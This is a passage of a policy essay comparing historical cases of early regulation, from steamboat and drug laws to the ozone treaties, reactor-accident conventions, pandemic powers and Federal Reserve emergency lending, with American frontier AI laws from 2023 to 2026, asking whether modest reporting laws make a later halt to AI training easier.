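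Interest in legislation grew after the guidelines came out in June 1976, which suggests they had not satisfied the demand for a law. That summer the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted some of the gene-splicing work at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In March 1977 a committee of federal agencies recommended a law to extend the guidelines to everyone. For about a year the guidelines seem to have encouraged legislation, because they gave Congress a ready text and left an obvious gap in coverage.

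Interest in legislation collapsed when the danger began to look smaller. At a meeting in Falmouth, Massachusetts, in June 1977, specialists in infectious disease concluded that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to become an epidemic germ by accident. Later that year the biologist Stanley Cohen reported that bacteria could join foreign DNA to their own without a scientist's help. Senator Edward Kennedy, who had sponsored the strictest of the main bills, withdrew his support. In the model, p had fallen below the threshold. The NIH began to relax its own guidelines soon afterwards, which officials would have had no reason to do if interest in a law had faded merely because the guidelines had taken its place.

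However, the new estimates came from people with a stake in the outcome, as biologists were lobbying hard against the bills. In *Molecular Politics* (1994), the historian Susan Wright argued that the discussion had narrowed to the chance of an accidental epidemic from one weakened strain, while other hazards got less attention. The guidelines also made it easier for legislators to accept the reassuring estimates, since most of the research would remain under some control if the bills failed. In that way the guidelines probably helped defeat the bills, but I doubt they would have been enough without the change in the science.

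The order of events in gene splicing was also unusual: the halt came before the modest rule, and no earlier regulation had set a precedent for the halt. The people who would have to stop were few, knew one another, worked mostly with public money and had not yet built an industry on the work.

### Agency capacity, burden of proof and industry interest

| Case | Who applied the early rule | Who had to prove what | What the regulated wanted | What followed |
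|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steamboats, 1838 | Part-time inspectors, paid by owners | Owners had to rebut a presumption of negligence after an explosion | In the west, inspection at public expense | Much stronger law after 14 years |
| Drugs, 1906 | A permanent agency | Officials had to prove a violation after the sale | A narrow law | Safety review in 1938, proof of effectiveness in 1962 |
| Cars, 1960 | A state board | The board had to find devices that worked | One national standard | Federal limits in 1965, strict ones in 1970 |
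| Chemicals, 1976 | A permanent agency | The agency had to prove risk and rule out milder measures | The existing law, until states acted | Reform after 40 years |
| Gene splicing, 1976 | The agency that funded the research | Researchers had to show that their precautions were sufficient | No statute | No statute |

The drug case is the strongest evidence that an early law helps by creating an agency. FDA officials traced the poison, recovered it and told Congress what power they had lacked. In the model, such an agency lowers C, the cost of acting. Its staff also have a proposal ready when a policy window opens. But the EPA, a larger agency with more scientists, could not get rid of asbestos. And a strong steamboat law was passed even though the inspectors of 1838 hardly amounted to an agency.

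The burden of proof explains more of the difference. Suppose a regulator thinks a product has a 50 percent chance of being seriously harmful. The product stays on sale if the regulator must be 90 percent sure of harm before acting, but stays off the market if the company must make the regulator 90 percent sure of safety. The two rules give opposite results whenever the chance of harm is between 10 and 90 percent, as it is for many new technologies. Kelsey could stop thalidomide because she was not convinced it was safe, whereas the EPA spent ten years trying to convince a court.

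Most AI reporting laws resemble the 1906 drug law in that a company may train and release a model unless officials find a violation. The officials usually depend on the company for the facts. Such a law could still create an agency that later gains the power to withhold permission, as the FDA did, but the FDA gained that power only after 32 years and a mass poisoning.

Industries supported federal law when it was better for them than the alternative. Carmakers and chemical companies wanted to escape conflicting state rules, western shipowners wanted someone else to pay for inspections, and meatpackers wanted to win back customers. In each case the support made some federal law easier to pass, and the companies then bargained over its contents. None of them wanted a law that would stop them from making their product. An AI company might well accept national safety standards to avoid fifty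 sets of state rules, but avoiding those rules gives it no reason to accept a halt to training.

### The steamboat argument against SB 1047

*Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags*, a 2026 note in the Washington University Law Review, compares California's vetoed AI bill, SB 1047, with the steamboat acts, the food and drug laws of 1906 and Britain's Red Flag Act. It concludes that the bill repeated common mistakes of early regulation, and it calls for technical expertise, central oversight and rules that can adapt.

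Its most persuasive comparison concerns scope. The 1906 act regulated the labels on medicines but not their safety. SB 1047 covered models based on the computation and money used to train them, which are poor measures of what a model can do. DeepSeek's cheap model was one sign that the bill's $100 million minimum would soon be outdated. The note cites another sign, which is that by early 2025 Anthropic had reportedly spent only a few tens of millions of dollars on a model trained with almost as much computation as the bill specified. From 2027, a state agency could have updated the computation figure but not the dollar minimum.

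The comparison with steamboats is weaker. The note likens SB 1047 to the vague act of 1838 because both left many details for later. But the 1838 act left them to scattered inspectors, and nobody had the authority to make the inspectors agree. SB 1047 would have left them to a state agency and a board of experts, which is much closer to the arrangement of 1852. The note also says that the 1852 act lacked a central regulatory body and that Congress created one only in 1871. But Mashaw describes the supervising inspectors of 1852 as a board with broad powers to make rules, grant licences and settle cases. The 1871 act strengthened this existing central control.

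Britain's Red Flag Act limited road locomotives from 1865 to four miles an hour, or two in towns, and required someone to walk at least 60 yards ahead with a red flag. Parliament wrote the rules for steam engines of up to 14 tons, but they later applied to light motor cars too, and Parliament did not repeal them until 1896. The note blames the 1838 steamboat act for being too vague, but the Red Flag Act was very specific, and no official could revise either law as the machines changed. This is a good reason to give an agency the power to update an AI law, but not to prefer detailed rules.

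The note's test of a first law is how many accidents it prevented, and the 1838 act failed that test. The note doesn't address whether Congress would have passed the 1852 act sooner, later or not at all if it had done nothing in 1838. Herbert Lin argued for signing SB 1047 because people would improve a flawed law once it was in force. The steamboat acts are at least compatible with that argument, but they also show how slow the improvement can be. In 1840, a Senate committee recommended many of the technical rules that Congress adopted 12 years later in the 1852 act.

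## History of treaties and emergency powers: ozone, reactor accidents, pandemics and bank rescues

The early rules on steamboats, drugs, cars, chemicals and gene splicing were all American, and American officials could strengthen them without other countries' agreement. A halt to AI training might need several governments to agree, or one government to act within days. Governments have done both. They gave up ozone-destroying chemicals under a treaty, and in March 2020 they closed much of their economies and rescued the financial system within a few weeks.

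### The ozone treaties

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) once cooled refrigerators and propelled aerosol sprays. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland suggested that these gases drift into the upper atmosphere, break apart and release chlorine, which destroys the ozone that shields the ground from ultraviolet light. American companies reacted before the federal government did. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe 1997), a history of the largest producer, DuPont, recounts that Johnson Wax gave up CFC sprays in 1975 and that other big consumer brands followed. EPA's *Government Ban on Fluorocarbon Gases in Aerosol Products Begins October 15* (1978) puts aerosol emissions at 511 million pounds in 1973 and about 300 million in 1977. The 1978 federal ban on non-essential CFC sprays therefore partly completed a decline that was already under way.

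A year before the ban, Congress added a less noticed clause to the Clean Air Act. It directed the head of the EPA to regulate any substance that "may reasonably be anticipated" to damage the ozone layer and so endanger health. Benedick, who later led the American side in the treaty talks, stressed in *The Case of the Montreal Protocol* (2005) that this clause did not require the government to prove harm.

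Binding international rules took another decade. In March 1985 governments adopted the Vienna Convention, which committed them to do research and exchange information but not to cut anything. Two months later, British scientists reported that ozone over Antarctica each spring was about 40 percent lower than in the 1960s. Talks on cuts began in December 1986, and in September 1987 the United States and 22 other countries signed the Montreal Protocol. It committed them to halving production of certain CFCs by 1998, according to EPA's *Regulatory History of CFCs and Other Stratospheric Ozone-Depleting Chemicals* (1993). In 1990 they agreed to end that production by 2000.

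Historians can read the spray-can ban as a hindrance to further action on ozone. According to *Ozone depletion revisited*, an article from the early 1980s, the ban "appeared to have met public safety concerns". When the EPA proposed in 1980 to control other uses of CFCs, DuPont helped set up a lobby, the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy. Maxwell and Briscoe think the lobby was hardly necessary, because the public and the press had lost interest once the sprays were gone. DuPont stopped paying for research on substitutes. Meanwhile, refrigeration, car air conditioning and foam used more CFCs every year, and by the mid-1980s this growth had more than offset the reduction from the ban. In the expected-cost model, people had underestimated r, the share of the harm that stricter action could still avert.

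But the lull had other causes. In 1982 and 1983 the National Academy of Sciences cut its estimate of eventual ozone loss to between 2 and 4 percent, and President Ronald Reagan had taken office promising less regulation. Either could have stalled new rules even if Americans had still been using CFC sprays. Militello (2019) adds in *The Battle of Montreal* that the fall in consumption made even the existing bans look like an overreaction. After an early law, people may become complacent because they think it has solved the problem, but they may also decide that the problem was never serious.

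The 1977 clause had the opposite effect. In 1980 the EPA formally stated that continued CFC emissions were a growing threat to health. In *Clean Air Warrior*, from the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), a lawyer recalls that this finding was waiting on officials' desks when the Reagan administration arrived. The administration did not act on it, and NRDC, an environmental group, sued in November 1984, six months before the British scientists published. The settlement gave the EPA a deadline to regulate or explain why it would not. In *Evaluation of Litigation Risks in Relation to Government Decisions*, State Department lawyers Colson and Kennedy (1987) noted that the deadline did not require the EPA to regulate, but they doubted that a court would let the agency do nothing after it had put such a large risk on record.

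American diplomats wanted a treaty partly because of this threat. In June 1987, Benedick briefed the deputy secretary of state in *Domestic Policy Council Meeting on Protocol to Control Ozone-Depleting Chemicals* (Benedick, 1987) and attached two earlier documents. In the first, from November 1986, officials asked for authority to negotiate and said one important goal was to spare American industry from rules that the Clean Air Act might impose on it alone. The second was a letter in which Secretary of State George Shultz warned that the worst outcome for industry would be new American controls on top of the 1978 ban, with no controls abroad.

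Shultz and Benedick had reason to play up this danger to colleagues who disliked regulation, but the companies behaved as if it were real. By mid-1986, DuPont's environmental manager for CFCs and the head of the Alliance both believed that strict American rules were coming. In September of that year, the Alliance accepted the idea of a global limit, which would bind European rivals too. Carmakers had reasoned the same way in the 1960s about rules that differed between states.

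The spray-can ban had also given producers less reason to defend CFCs. It left American factories with too much capacity, held prices flat for more than a decade and, by Maxwell and Briscoe's account, took about 20 percent of the world market away from American producers. Substitutes would sell for five to ten times as much, but customers would not pay that while CFCs were available. A worldwide ban would therefore give DuPont a better business than CFCs had become. In the model, the first ban had lowered K, political resistance, for the second. This is hard to apply to AI, because a reporting law does not make AI models unprofitable and AI companies have no substitute to sell during a halt.

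American negotiators could also point to the ban as proof that people could live without CFC sprays. According to *Ozone Diplomacy* (2019), an essay that draws on Benedick's book of the same name, the United States, Canada, the Nordic countries and Switzerland used this argument in 1983 to propose a worldwide ban. But in June 1987 the Domestic Policy Council, a cabinet group, told Reagan that other governments had refused to count the 1978 ban towards American cuts because the United States was still the largest consumer, and Reagan dropped the request for credit.

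The treaty was nearly much weaker. Papers in the National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan Climate Hero* (2024) show that Interior Secretary Donald Hodel and several agencies opposed any firm commitment beyond a 20 percent cut. Officials at the EPA and the State Department replied that such a treaty might be worse than none, because it would give "a false sense of having taken sufficient action". Governor Newsom used almost the same words about SB 1047. The president's economic advisers then calculated that a freeze and a 20 percent cut would prevent about 992,900 American deaths, with benefits roughly 100 times the cost, and that cutting another 30 percent would prevent 78,700 more. Reagan approved both cuts. He also chose to make them automatic unless opponents could get two-thirds of the treaty's members to vote to stop them.

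Accounts differ on how much the ozone hole contributed to the Montreal Protocol. Maxwell and Briscoe call it a political trigger, although scientists could not yet explain it. Militello thinks it had a negligible influence on the talks, and Benedick recalls that most scientists treated it as an anomaly. Aircraft measurements produced the first strong evidence that chlorine was responsible during the final negotiating session, but scientists announced it about two weeks after the signing. If Militello is right, a law that forced officials to decide contributed more than the ozone hole did. That would be encouraging for AI, where the evidence after an incident may be just as ambiguous. But that law required the EPA to act on a reasonable suspicion, and laws that only require AI companies to file reports contain no such duty.

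### The same design for climate

The United Nations climate convention of 1992 followed the ozone pattern of a framework first and binding cuts later. Diplomats also copied the ozone treaty's scientific assessments. Benedick says that in 1987 he proposed a similar international body to assess climate science, and governments founded the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change the next year. Climate change was also getting political attention before the convention. Resources for the Future's *Negotiating Agreements on Global Change* lists a conference in Toronto in 1988 and meetings of heads of state in The Hague and Paris in 1989.

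The Montreal Protocol followed the Vienna Convention after two and a half years, but the climate convention took five and a half years to produce the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, which set binding limits for rich countries only. In the summer of 1997, the US Senate had voted 95 to 0 against joining any treaty that bound only rich countries. The United States never ratified Kyoto, and Canada withdrew from it in 2011. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, each country sets its own target. Global carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels are now more than 50% higher than in 1990.

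Maxwell and Briscoe expected this in 1997, the year the Kyoto Protocol was adopted. A few chemical companies stood to profit from the ozone treaty, and its costs were spread thinly over the buyers of refrigerators and air conditioners. Carbon limits would impose heavy costs on particular industries for a benefit that everyone shared. American companies also had little reason in 1992 to fear strict domestic limits if the climate talks failed. The ozone precedent gave climate negotiators a design to copy, which lowered C, the cost of acting, but it did not reduce the resistance. A treaty to halt AI training would face something closer to the climate problem.

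### Three reactor accidents and one agency

On March 28, 1979, part of the core of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania melted, though very little radiation escaped. For nearly a year the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission granted no new operating licences while it revised its rules on training and emergency planning. In December the industry set up its own inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. The licensing pause was a large-scale response, though limited to new reactors, and it required no new law because reactors already needed the commission's permission to start.

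Other governments sent observers and reviewed their own plants, but they saw no need for a treaty. According to *The IAEA Emergency Response System*, the accident led the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), to which both sides in the Cold War belonged, to issue non-binding guidelines on how countries should exchange information and help one another in a nuclear emergency.

On April 26, 1986, a reactor exploded at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine. The Soviet government admitted it only after workers at a Swedish power station detected radiation two days later. On May 21 the IAEA's board started the process of drafting two agreements. The IAEA's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* records that the agency's members adopted both at a special session that ended on September 26, five months after the explosion. One obliges countries to warn others of an accident whose radiation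 could cross a border, and the other deals with emergency assistance. The warning convention took effect on October 27, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*.

The IAEA's record of the negotiations includes the older voluntary guidelines alongside the working drafts. Negotiators therefore began with a text, a place to meet and experts whom both blocs trusted, and the Soviet Union didn't have to join anything new to take part. This is a fairly clear case of a weak early measure saving time in a crisis. But the guidelines had existed for more than a year before Chernobyl, and no one had made them binding. Fallout across Europe gave governments a reason to do so, and Soviet secrecy made it clear that they needed a binding duty to report accidents.

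By the time of the Fukushima accident in March 2011, the IAEA had more experience than in 1986 and two conventions already in force. Its members endorsed an action plan that September, but it was voluntary. Switzerland later proposed a binding amendment to a 1994 nuclear safety treaty that would have required improvements to old reactors, but in 2015 governments settled for a declaration without legal force. Most of the radioactive material had blown out over the Pacific, which left few countries besides Japan with contaminated land. Governments had also filled the most obvious gap in 1986 by creating a duty to warn. The conventions of that year may therefore have reduced the demand for new ones.

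The IAEA existed at the time of all three accidents, so it can't explain why only Chernobyl led to treaties. Harm across borders is a better explanation, though three accidents are too few to prove much. The Chernobyl conventions don't restrict any country's reactors. They resemble the AI reporting laws that some people hope will lead to something stronger. The countries that gave up nuclear power after Chernobyl or Fukushima decided to do so on their own.

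### COVID-19

Before 2020, governments had prepared for a pandemic far more thoroughly than they have for an AI emergency. After the 2003 SARS outbreak, they revised the International Health Regulations, which require countries to tell the World Health Organization about a possible international health emergency within 24 hours of assessing it. In the United States, a 2004 law let officials authorise unapproved tests and vaccines in an emergency, and a 2006 law set up an agency to pay for developing them.

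A little-noticed amendment can later support a drastic measure, as happened in England. In 2008 Parliament updated an old public health law, partly to match the new international regulations, and gave ministers power to restrict movement and gatherings during an outbreak. Ministers used that power on March 26, 2020, to order almost everyone in England to stay at home. But the amendment probably saved little time, because Parliament passed a separate 300-page emergency act that same week, six days after the government introduced it, and could presumably have added a lockdown power if ministers had lacked one.

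Similar legal powers also produced very different results in South Korea and the United States. After a 2015 outbreak of the MERS virus, South Korea allowed emergency approval of new tests, much as American law did. Both countries approved their first COVID-19 test on February 4, 2020. Korean officials had already asked private companies to make tests and were soon testing more than 10,000 people a day. American officials relied on a government test that turned out to be faulty, and their emergency rules kept most other laboratories from using their own tests until February 29. The American law slowed the response because it added an approval step that officials did not have the staff or plans to handle quickly. Korea's advantage may have come as much from its recent experience of an outbreak as from its law.

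The international rules neither triggered nor prevented drastic action. The WHO declared an emergency on January 30, but most Western governments waited until March to impose lockdowns. The rules also aim to avoid needless interference with travel and trade, and the WHO advised against travel restrictions, but governments closed their borders once they were frightened enough. In the model, their estimate of the danger, p, had risen so far that the precedent hardly mattered.

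Preparation greatly sped up vaccines. The American government paid companies to build factories before trials finished, and on December 11, 2020, it authorised the first vaccine under a 2004 law. Hardly anyone had a reason to oppose these steps.

Efforts to prevent the next pandemic went much more slowly. In *Warning Shots Probably Wouldn't Change The Picture Much*, Nate Soares (So8res, 2022) used gain-of-function research, which makes viruses more dangerous, as a test case. Few people profit from it, and a pandemic had just killed millions. If governments could not ban it even then, he argued, nobody should expect them to stop AI development, which has enormous commercial interests behind it.

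One commenter replied that most officials believed the virus had come from animals, so they did not see a ban on risky laboratory work as the obvious lesson. The researcher Rob Bensinger answered that governments had also neglected vaccine development, which would help whatever the virus's origin. Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI development, pointed out that governments can fail at an easy task and still manage a harder one, so a single example proves little. Another commenter thought slowing the spread of nuclear weapons had been harder than banning this research would be, because many countries wanted the weapons.

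The United States had already paused funding for some gain-of-function research in 2014 and replaced the pause with case-by-case review in 2017. A 2021 Senate bill to ban the funding stalled, so the earlier pause did not make a ban easy to pass even after COVID-19. In May 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to suspend funding for dangerous gain-of-function research until they had a stricter policy. Soares's example is therefore weaker than it was in 2022, although the order came five years after the pandemic began and followed a change of president.

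The COVID-19 pandemic made later emergency action harder in some places. Higgs's ratchet predicts that governments keep some of the powers they take in a crisis, but by September 2021 at least 26 American states had passed laws weakening public health powers, according to Kaiser Health News. Drastic action can provoke opposition, and if a government halted AI training over a risk that later looked like a false alarm, it might find a second halt much harder.

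### Five proposed conditions for an agreement

Some AI governance researchers have compared these disasters to find out when a shock leads to an international agreement. They propose five conditions: an existing institution that can bring countries together, a clear cause, harm that crosses borders, governments whose interests align, and a solution ready to use. The table applies these conditions to the cases above and to the climate convention.

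| Case | Institution | Clear cause | Harm across borders | Aligned interests | Ready solution | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | Yes | Yes | No | Little reason to negotiate | Domestic reforms | No treaty |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Binding duties to warn and assist |
| Ozone, 1987 | Yes | Disputed | Predicted | Only late in the talks | Partly | Binding cuts |
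| Climate, 1992 | Yes | Largely | Predicted | No | Partly | Framework without binding cuts |
| Fukushima, 2011 | Yes | Yes | Little | No | Partly | Voluntary plan |
| COVID-19, 2020 | Yes | Disputed | Yes | No | Partly | Binding agreement with weak duties |

Chernobyl meets all five conditions, but the ozone treaty, the only case here that banned anything, does not. Its negotiators acted on a theory about future harm. At an early meeting recorded by the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), a speaker praised the Vienna Convention because countries had agreed to cooperate before the damage was widespread. A clear cause and visible harm may make agreement easier, but governments can agree without them if delay looks harmful enough and companies expect to gain.

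COVID-19 also fits the list of conditions poorly, for a different reason. WHO members adopted a pandemic agreement in May 2025, although governments still disagreed about the origin of the virus and the United States had announced that it would leave the organisation. The agreement gives the WHO no power to order lockdowns or travel bans, and negotiators left its most contested part, on sharing virus samples and the vaccines made from them, to a later annex. If the agreement counts as a success, two of the conditions have to be dropped. It could instead be called a failure because it is weak, but the list would then apply only to strong agreements, and the table contains only one.

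The six cases are well-known ones chosen by hand, and the result was presented as a rough map. Five yes-or-no conditions allow 32 combinations, so six cases can't show which conditions matter. An institution existed in every case, so the cases can't show what happens without one. It is also hard to judge whether governments' interests align separately from the outcome, because the best sign that they do is that the governments reach an agreement. The cause of an AI incident may be hard to establish, and AI currently lacks an equivalent of the IAEA. On this evidence, building such an agency in advance would probably make an agreement quicker to draft once governments wanted one.

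### Emergency lending in 2008 and 2020

The bank rescues needed no treaty. They allow an unusually direct comparison because the US central bank, the Federal Reserve, faced two financial panics 12 years apart and already had programmes from the first when the second began.

The Federal Reserve's authority to lend to businesses other than banks in "unusual and exigent circumstances" came from a clause that Congress passed in 1932. The Fed made 123 small loans under the clause in the 1930s and then left it unused for about 70 years. In 1991 Congress widened the kinds of security the Fed could accept, so that it could lend to investment firms in a crisis. Few people noticed the change, but the Fed relied on it in 2008.

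The earlier panic began on August 9, 2007, when the French bank BNP Paribas stopped withdrawals from three funds. On December 12, the Fed announced its first new programme, which auctioned loans to ordinary banks. The Fed did not offer regular emergency loans to securities dealers until March 2008, when the investment bank Bear Stearns was collapsing.

| Who needed the money | First announced | First lending | Revived | Lending resumed |
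|---|---|---|---|---|
| Securities dealers | March 16, 2008 | March 17, 2008 | March 17, 2020 | March 20, 2020 |
| Money market funds | September 19, 2008 | September 22, 2008 | March 18, 2020 | March 23, 2020 |
| Companies that borrow short-term | October 7, 2008 | October 27, 2008 | March 17, 2020 | April 14, 2020 |
| Consumer and small business borrowers | November 25, 2008 | March 2009 | March 23, 2020 | June 2020 |

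The Fed took 254 days to announce these four programmes in 2008 and six days to announce their successors in 2020. On March 19, 2020, it also reopened dollar lending to the nine foreign central banks that had received temporary help in 2008 and had no permanent arrangement.

Only part of the difference came from experience. In 2008 the panic spread from one market to another over many months, while in 2020 the pandemic hit every market at once and few people could argue that the borrowers were to blame, so K was lower. The Fed could also act quickly in 2008. It announced the programme for money market funds three days after a large fund reported losses that set off a run. The revived programmes took about as long to start lending as the originals had, and sometimes longer. Having a design ready seems to have sped up the decision more than the work that followed. A faster decision still helps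 in a financial panic, because an announcement can calm lenders before any money moves.

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 restricted the Fed's emergency lending. It prohibited loans designed to rescue a single failing company, as the Fed had done for the insurer AIG in 2008. New programmes had to be open to a broad group of borrowers, exclude insolvent ones and have the Treasury secretary's approval. These limits ruled out repeating some of the most unpopular rescues of 2008 but hardly delayed the pandemic programmes of 2020, because the Treasury secretary agreed at once. In December 2020 Congress ended several of the newer pandemic programmes and barred the Fed from simply reopening them. Even so, the Fed announced a new lending programme two days after Silicon Valley Bank failed on March 10, 2023.

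The 1932 clause and the 1991 amendment are the more useful precedents for AI because both were modest when Congress passed them. They mattered decades later because they let officials act without going back to Congress.

Lending also differs from a halt because the recipients want it. Officials met more resistance when they used an old emergency law to restrain people. In September 2020 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used a 1944 public health law to stop landlords from evicting many tenants. The Supreme Court ended the ban in August 2021, finding that Congress had not clearly authorised anything so broad. An agency that used a broad reading of an AI reporting law to stop a training run could expect the same objection, though the eviction ban had protected tenants for most of a year before the court ruled.

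## Frontier AI laws from 2023 to 2026 and the opposition to them

Like the ban on evictions, American regulation of advanced AI began with a broad reading of an old emergency law. In October 2023, President Joe Biden issued an order under the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law from 1950. It required companies to tell the government when they trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and what their safety tests had found. No company was then publicly known to have used that many operations. President Donald Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, before any court had ruled on whether the act could be used this way.

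By then Californian legislators had copied the number into SB 1047, which covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Later American laws on frontier developers kept that figure, although the order it came from was no longer in force. When a later text repeats an earlier one's definitions, it is fairly clear that legislators borrowed them, but it is harder to tell whether the borrowed definitions led to stronger duties.

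### From SB 1047 to SB 53

SB 1047 would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or similar harm. When Governor Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024, he asked a group of researchers to advise the state. Their report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), took no position on any bill. According to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), it was the first to outline the approach the state then adopted, in which companies choose their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and officials check the companies' claims.

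State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, rebuilt another of his bills, SB 53, around transparency and whistleblower protection (Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, July 2025). Newsom signed it exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047. The law requires large developers to publish a plan for assessing and limiting catastrophic risk, and to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. It does not require them to be able to shut a model down, and it does not let the state stop a release. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* describes disclosure as a way to gather the information that future AI policy will need.

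Herbert Lin predicted that opponents would help improve an AI law once it was in force. A little evidence supports this. Dean Ball, who opposed SB 1047, served on the advisory group for *Trust but Verify*, a guide to carrying out SB 53. But SB 53 dropped much of what Ball had disliked, so his participation may reflect changes to the bill more than a change in his views.

The law also seems to have given the state some expertise. Michael Chen, who helped write the report, now works at the Office of Emergency Services. But two members of the group went to Anthropic and OpenAI, which can pay far more than a state agency.

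### New York and Illinois copy California

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, three months before California enacted SB 53. The New York bill was stricter. It would have barred the release of models that posed certain risks, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to sign the act only if the legislature amended it. According to IAPP's *The new frontier*, the two states had disagreed markedly over definitions, duties and penalties, but the amendment brought New York "neatly into alignment with California". Hochul signed the act on December 19, 2025, and the amendment in March 2026. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2026) welcomed the result because it spared companies a patchwork of conflicting rules.

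Aligning the New York law with California's also weakened it. The law lost its ban on risky releases, and its largest fine for a first violation fell from $10 million to $1 million. In this case, a modest precedent limited how strong a later law became. Hochul might have insisted on cuts anyway, since technology companies were lobbying against the bill, but California's law gave her a finished, milder text that California Democrats had already defended. In the expected-cost model, SB 53 lowered C, the cost of acting, for laws of similar strength, and probably raised K, political resistance, for stronger ones.

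Illinois went slightly further with SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026. Dunne (2026), in *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*, notes that the law requires developers to have an independent party audit their safety practices, a duty no other American jurisdiction imposed. He thinks the three state laws were probably coordinated. If so, the same campaigners and legislators planned them as a series, and the first may have been more the start of that plan than a cause of the others.

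The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups the three laws by their common elements of transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The table compares them with the earlier measures and the first version of a later federal bill.

| Measure | Who has the main duties | Incident report due | Outside audit | Largest fine | Limit on models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
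| Executive order, 2023 (revoked) | Anyone training above 10²⁶ operations | No general rule | None | None of its own | None |
| SB 1047, 2024 (vetoed) | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations and $100 million | 72 hours | Yearly | 10% of the model's computing cost, 30% for repeats | No release at unreasonable risk |
| SB 53, 2025 | Developers above 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | None | $1 million per violation | None |
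| RAISE, as amended in 2026 | As in California | 72 hours | None | $1 million, $3 million for repeats | None |
| SB 315, 2026 | Large frontier developers | Required | Yearly from 2028 | Civil fines | None |
| FRONTIER bill, July 2026 | Developers above 10²⁶ operations, $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending over three years | Required | Yearly, plus continuing checks on the largest | $10 million a day per violation of an emergency order, $1 million a day for other violations | Emergency suspension |

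Legislators reused vocabulary from earlier texts. California's definition of catastrophic risk includes a threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, and the FRONTIER bill has almost the same figures. Legislators also carried over the terms "frontier developer" and "critical safety incident". This supports the forum commenter who valued the 2023 order mainly for the concepts it introduced.

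AI developers' legal duties have grown since SB 53 in 2025, but much of that growth restored what was lost when SB 1047 was vetoed. After SB 53, reporting deadlines got shorter, audits appeared and proposed fines rose. SB 1047 had already included a 72-hour reporting deadline, yearly audits and a limit on releases. For the cheapest model it covered, one with $100 million in computing costs, a first fine could have reached $10 million, ten times California's present maximum.

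Illinois will not require audits until 2028, but *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House body called the SI Force has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by December 31, 2026.

Copied definitions can also preserve a mistake. At Barnett's slowest rate of algorithmic progress, 3-fold a year, a model that took 10²⁶ operations to train in 2023 would take about 4 × 10²⁴ in 2026, far below the limit. The FRONTIER bill would let officials raise the limit by rule, but the official *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) mentions no power to lower it. Without that power, officials could exempt developers of large, harmless models but could not regulate the developer of a small, dangerous one.

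The same federal bill fixed another inherited flaw. California's main duties don't apply to a company with $100 million in revenue that has spent $2 billion on AI, because the state counts only revenue, but the federal bill would cover it.

### Congress tries to block the states

The campaign to preempt state AI laws began before any state had a frontier law, so those laws can't have started it. SB 1047 and hundreds of other state proposals had alarmed the industry, though. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI regulation for ten years. On July 1, while SB 53 was still a bill, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision.

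A second attempt, late in 2025, also failed. On December 11 Trump signed an executive order. Because a president can't repeal state laws, the order told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. It also threatened some states with the loss of broadband money. Perault and Ramaswamy (2025) had already offered one legal argument for such challenges in *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, published by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. They argued that the Constitution forbids states to burden interstate commerce excessively, and that bills like those in California and New York risked doing so.

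States kept regulating AI after the order. Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days later, and the Associated Press' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations. Some are forging ahead* (2026) found after six months that states were regulating AI more than before, though often through narrower laws. Opponents describe this growth as contagion. The R Street Institute's *AI Policy Contagion* counts more than 50 proposals in 2025 to regulate prices set by algorithms, along with laws in Nevada and Illinois that restrict AI in mental health care. These subjects have little to do with catastrophic risk, and laws on them could have spread without SB 53. States can also pull back, as Colorado did when it postponed its broad 2024 law against discrimination by AI systems before the law took effect.

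In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a national law. Manatt's *Major Federal AI Developments Signal a Rapidly Shifting Regulatory Landscape* lists seven priorities, including protecting children. Hayden (2026), in *Patchwork or Consensus?*, explains that the administration wanted "minimally burdensome" rules to replace state rules, and that it cited the Colorado law and the RAISE Act as examples of the danger of state rules. By then, the frontier laws had become one of the arguments for preemption.

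### Congress borrows from the states

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft called the Great American AI Act. The draft proposed preempting state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In exchange, it offered federal duties that closely followed the three state texts, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warned that the draft could override all three.

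The draft bill would also have given the federal government more capacity than any state had. According to the Institute for Law & AI, it included $100 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal office that tests AI models, and a system of independent organisations to check developers' safety work. Groups representing industry, civil society and labour all objected to the draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026).

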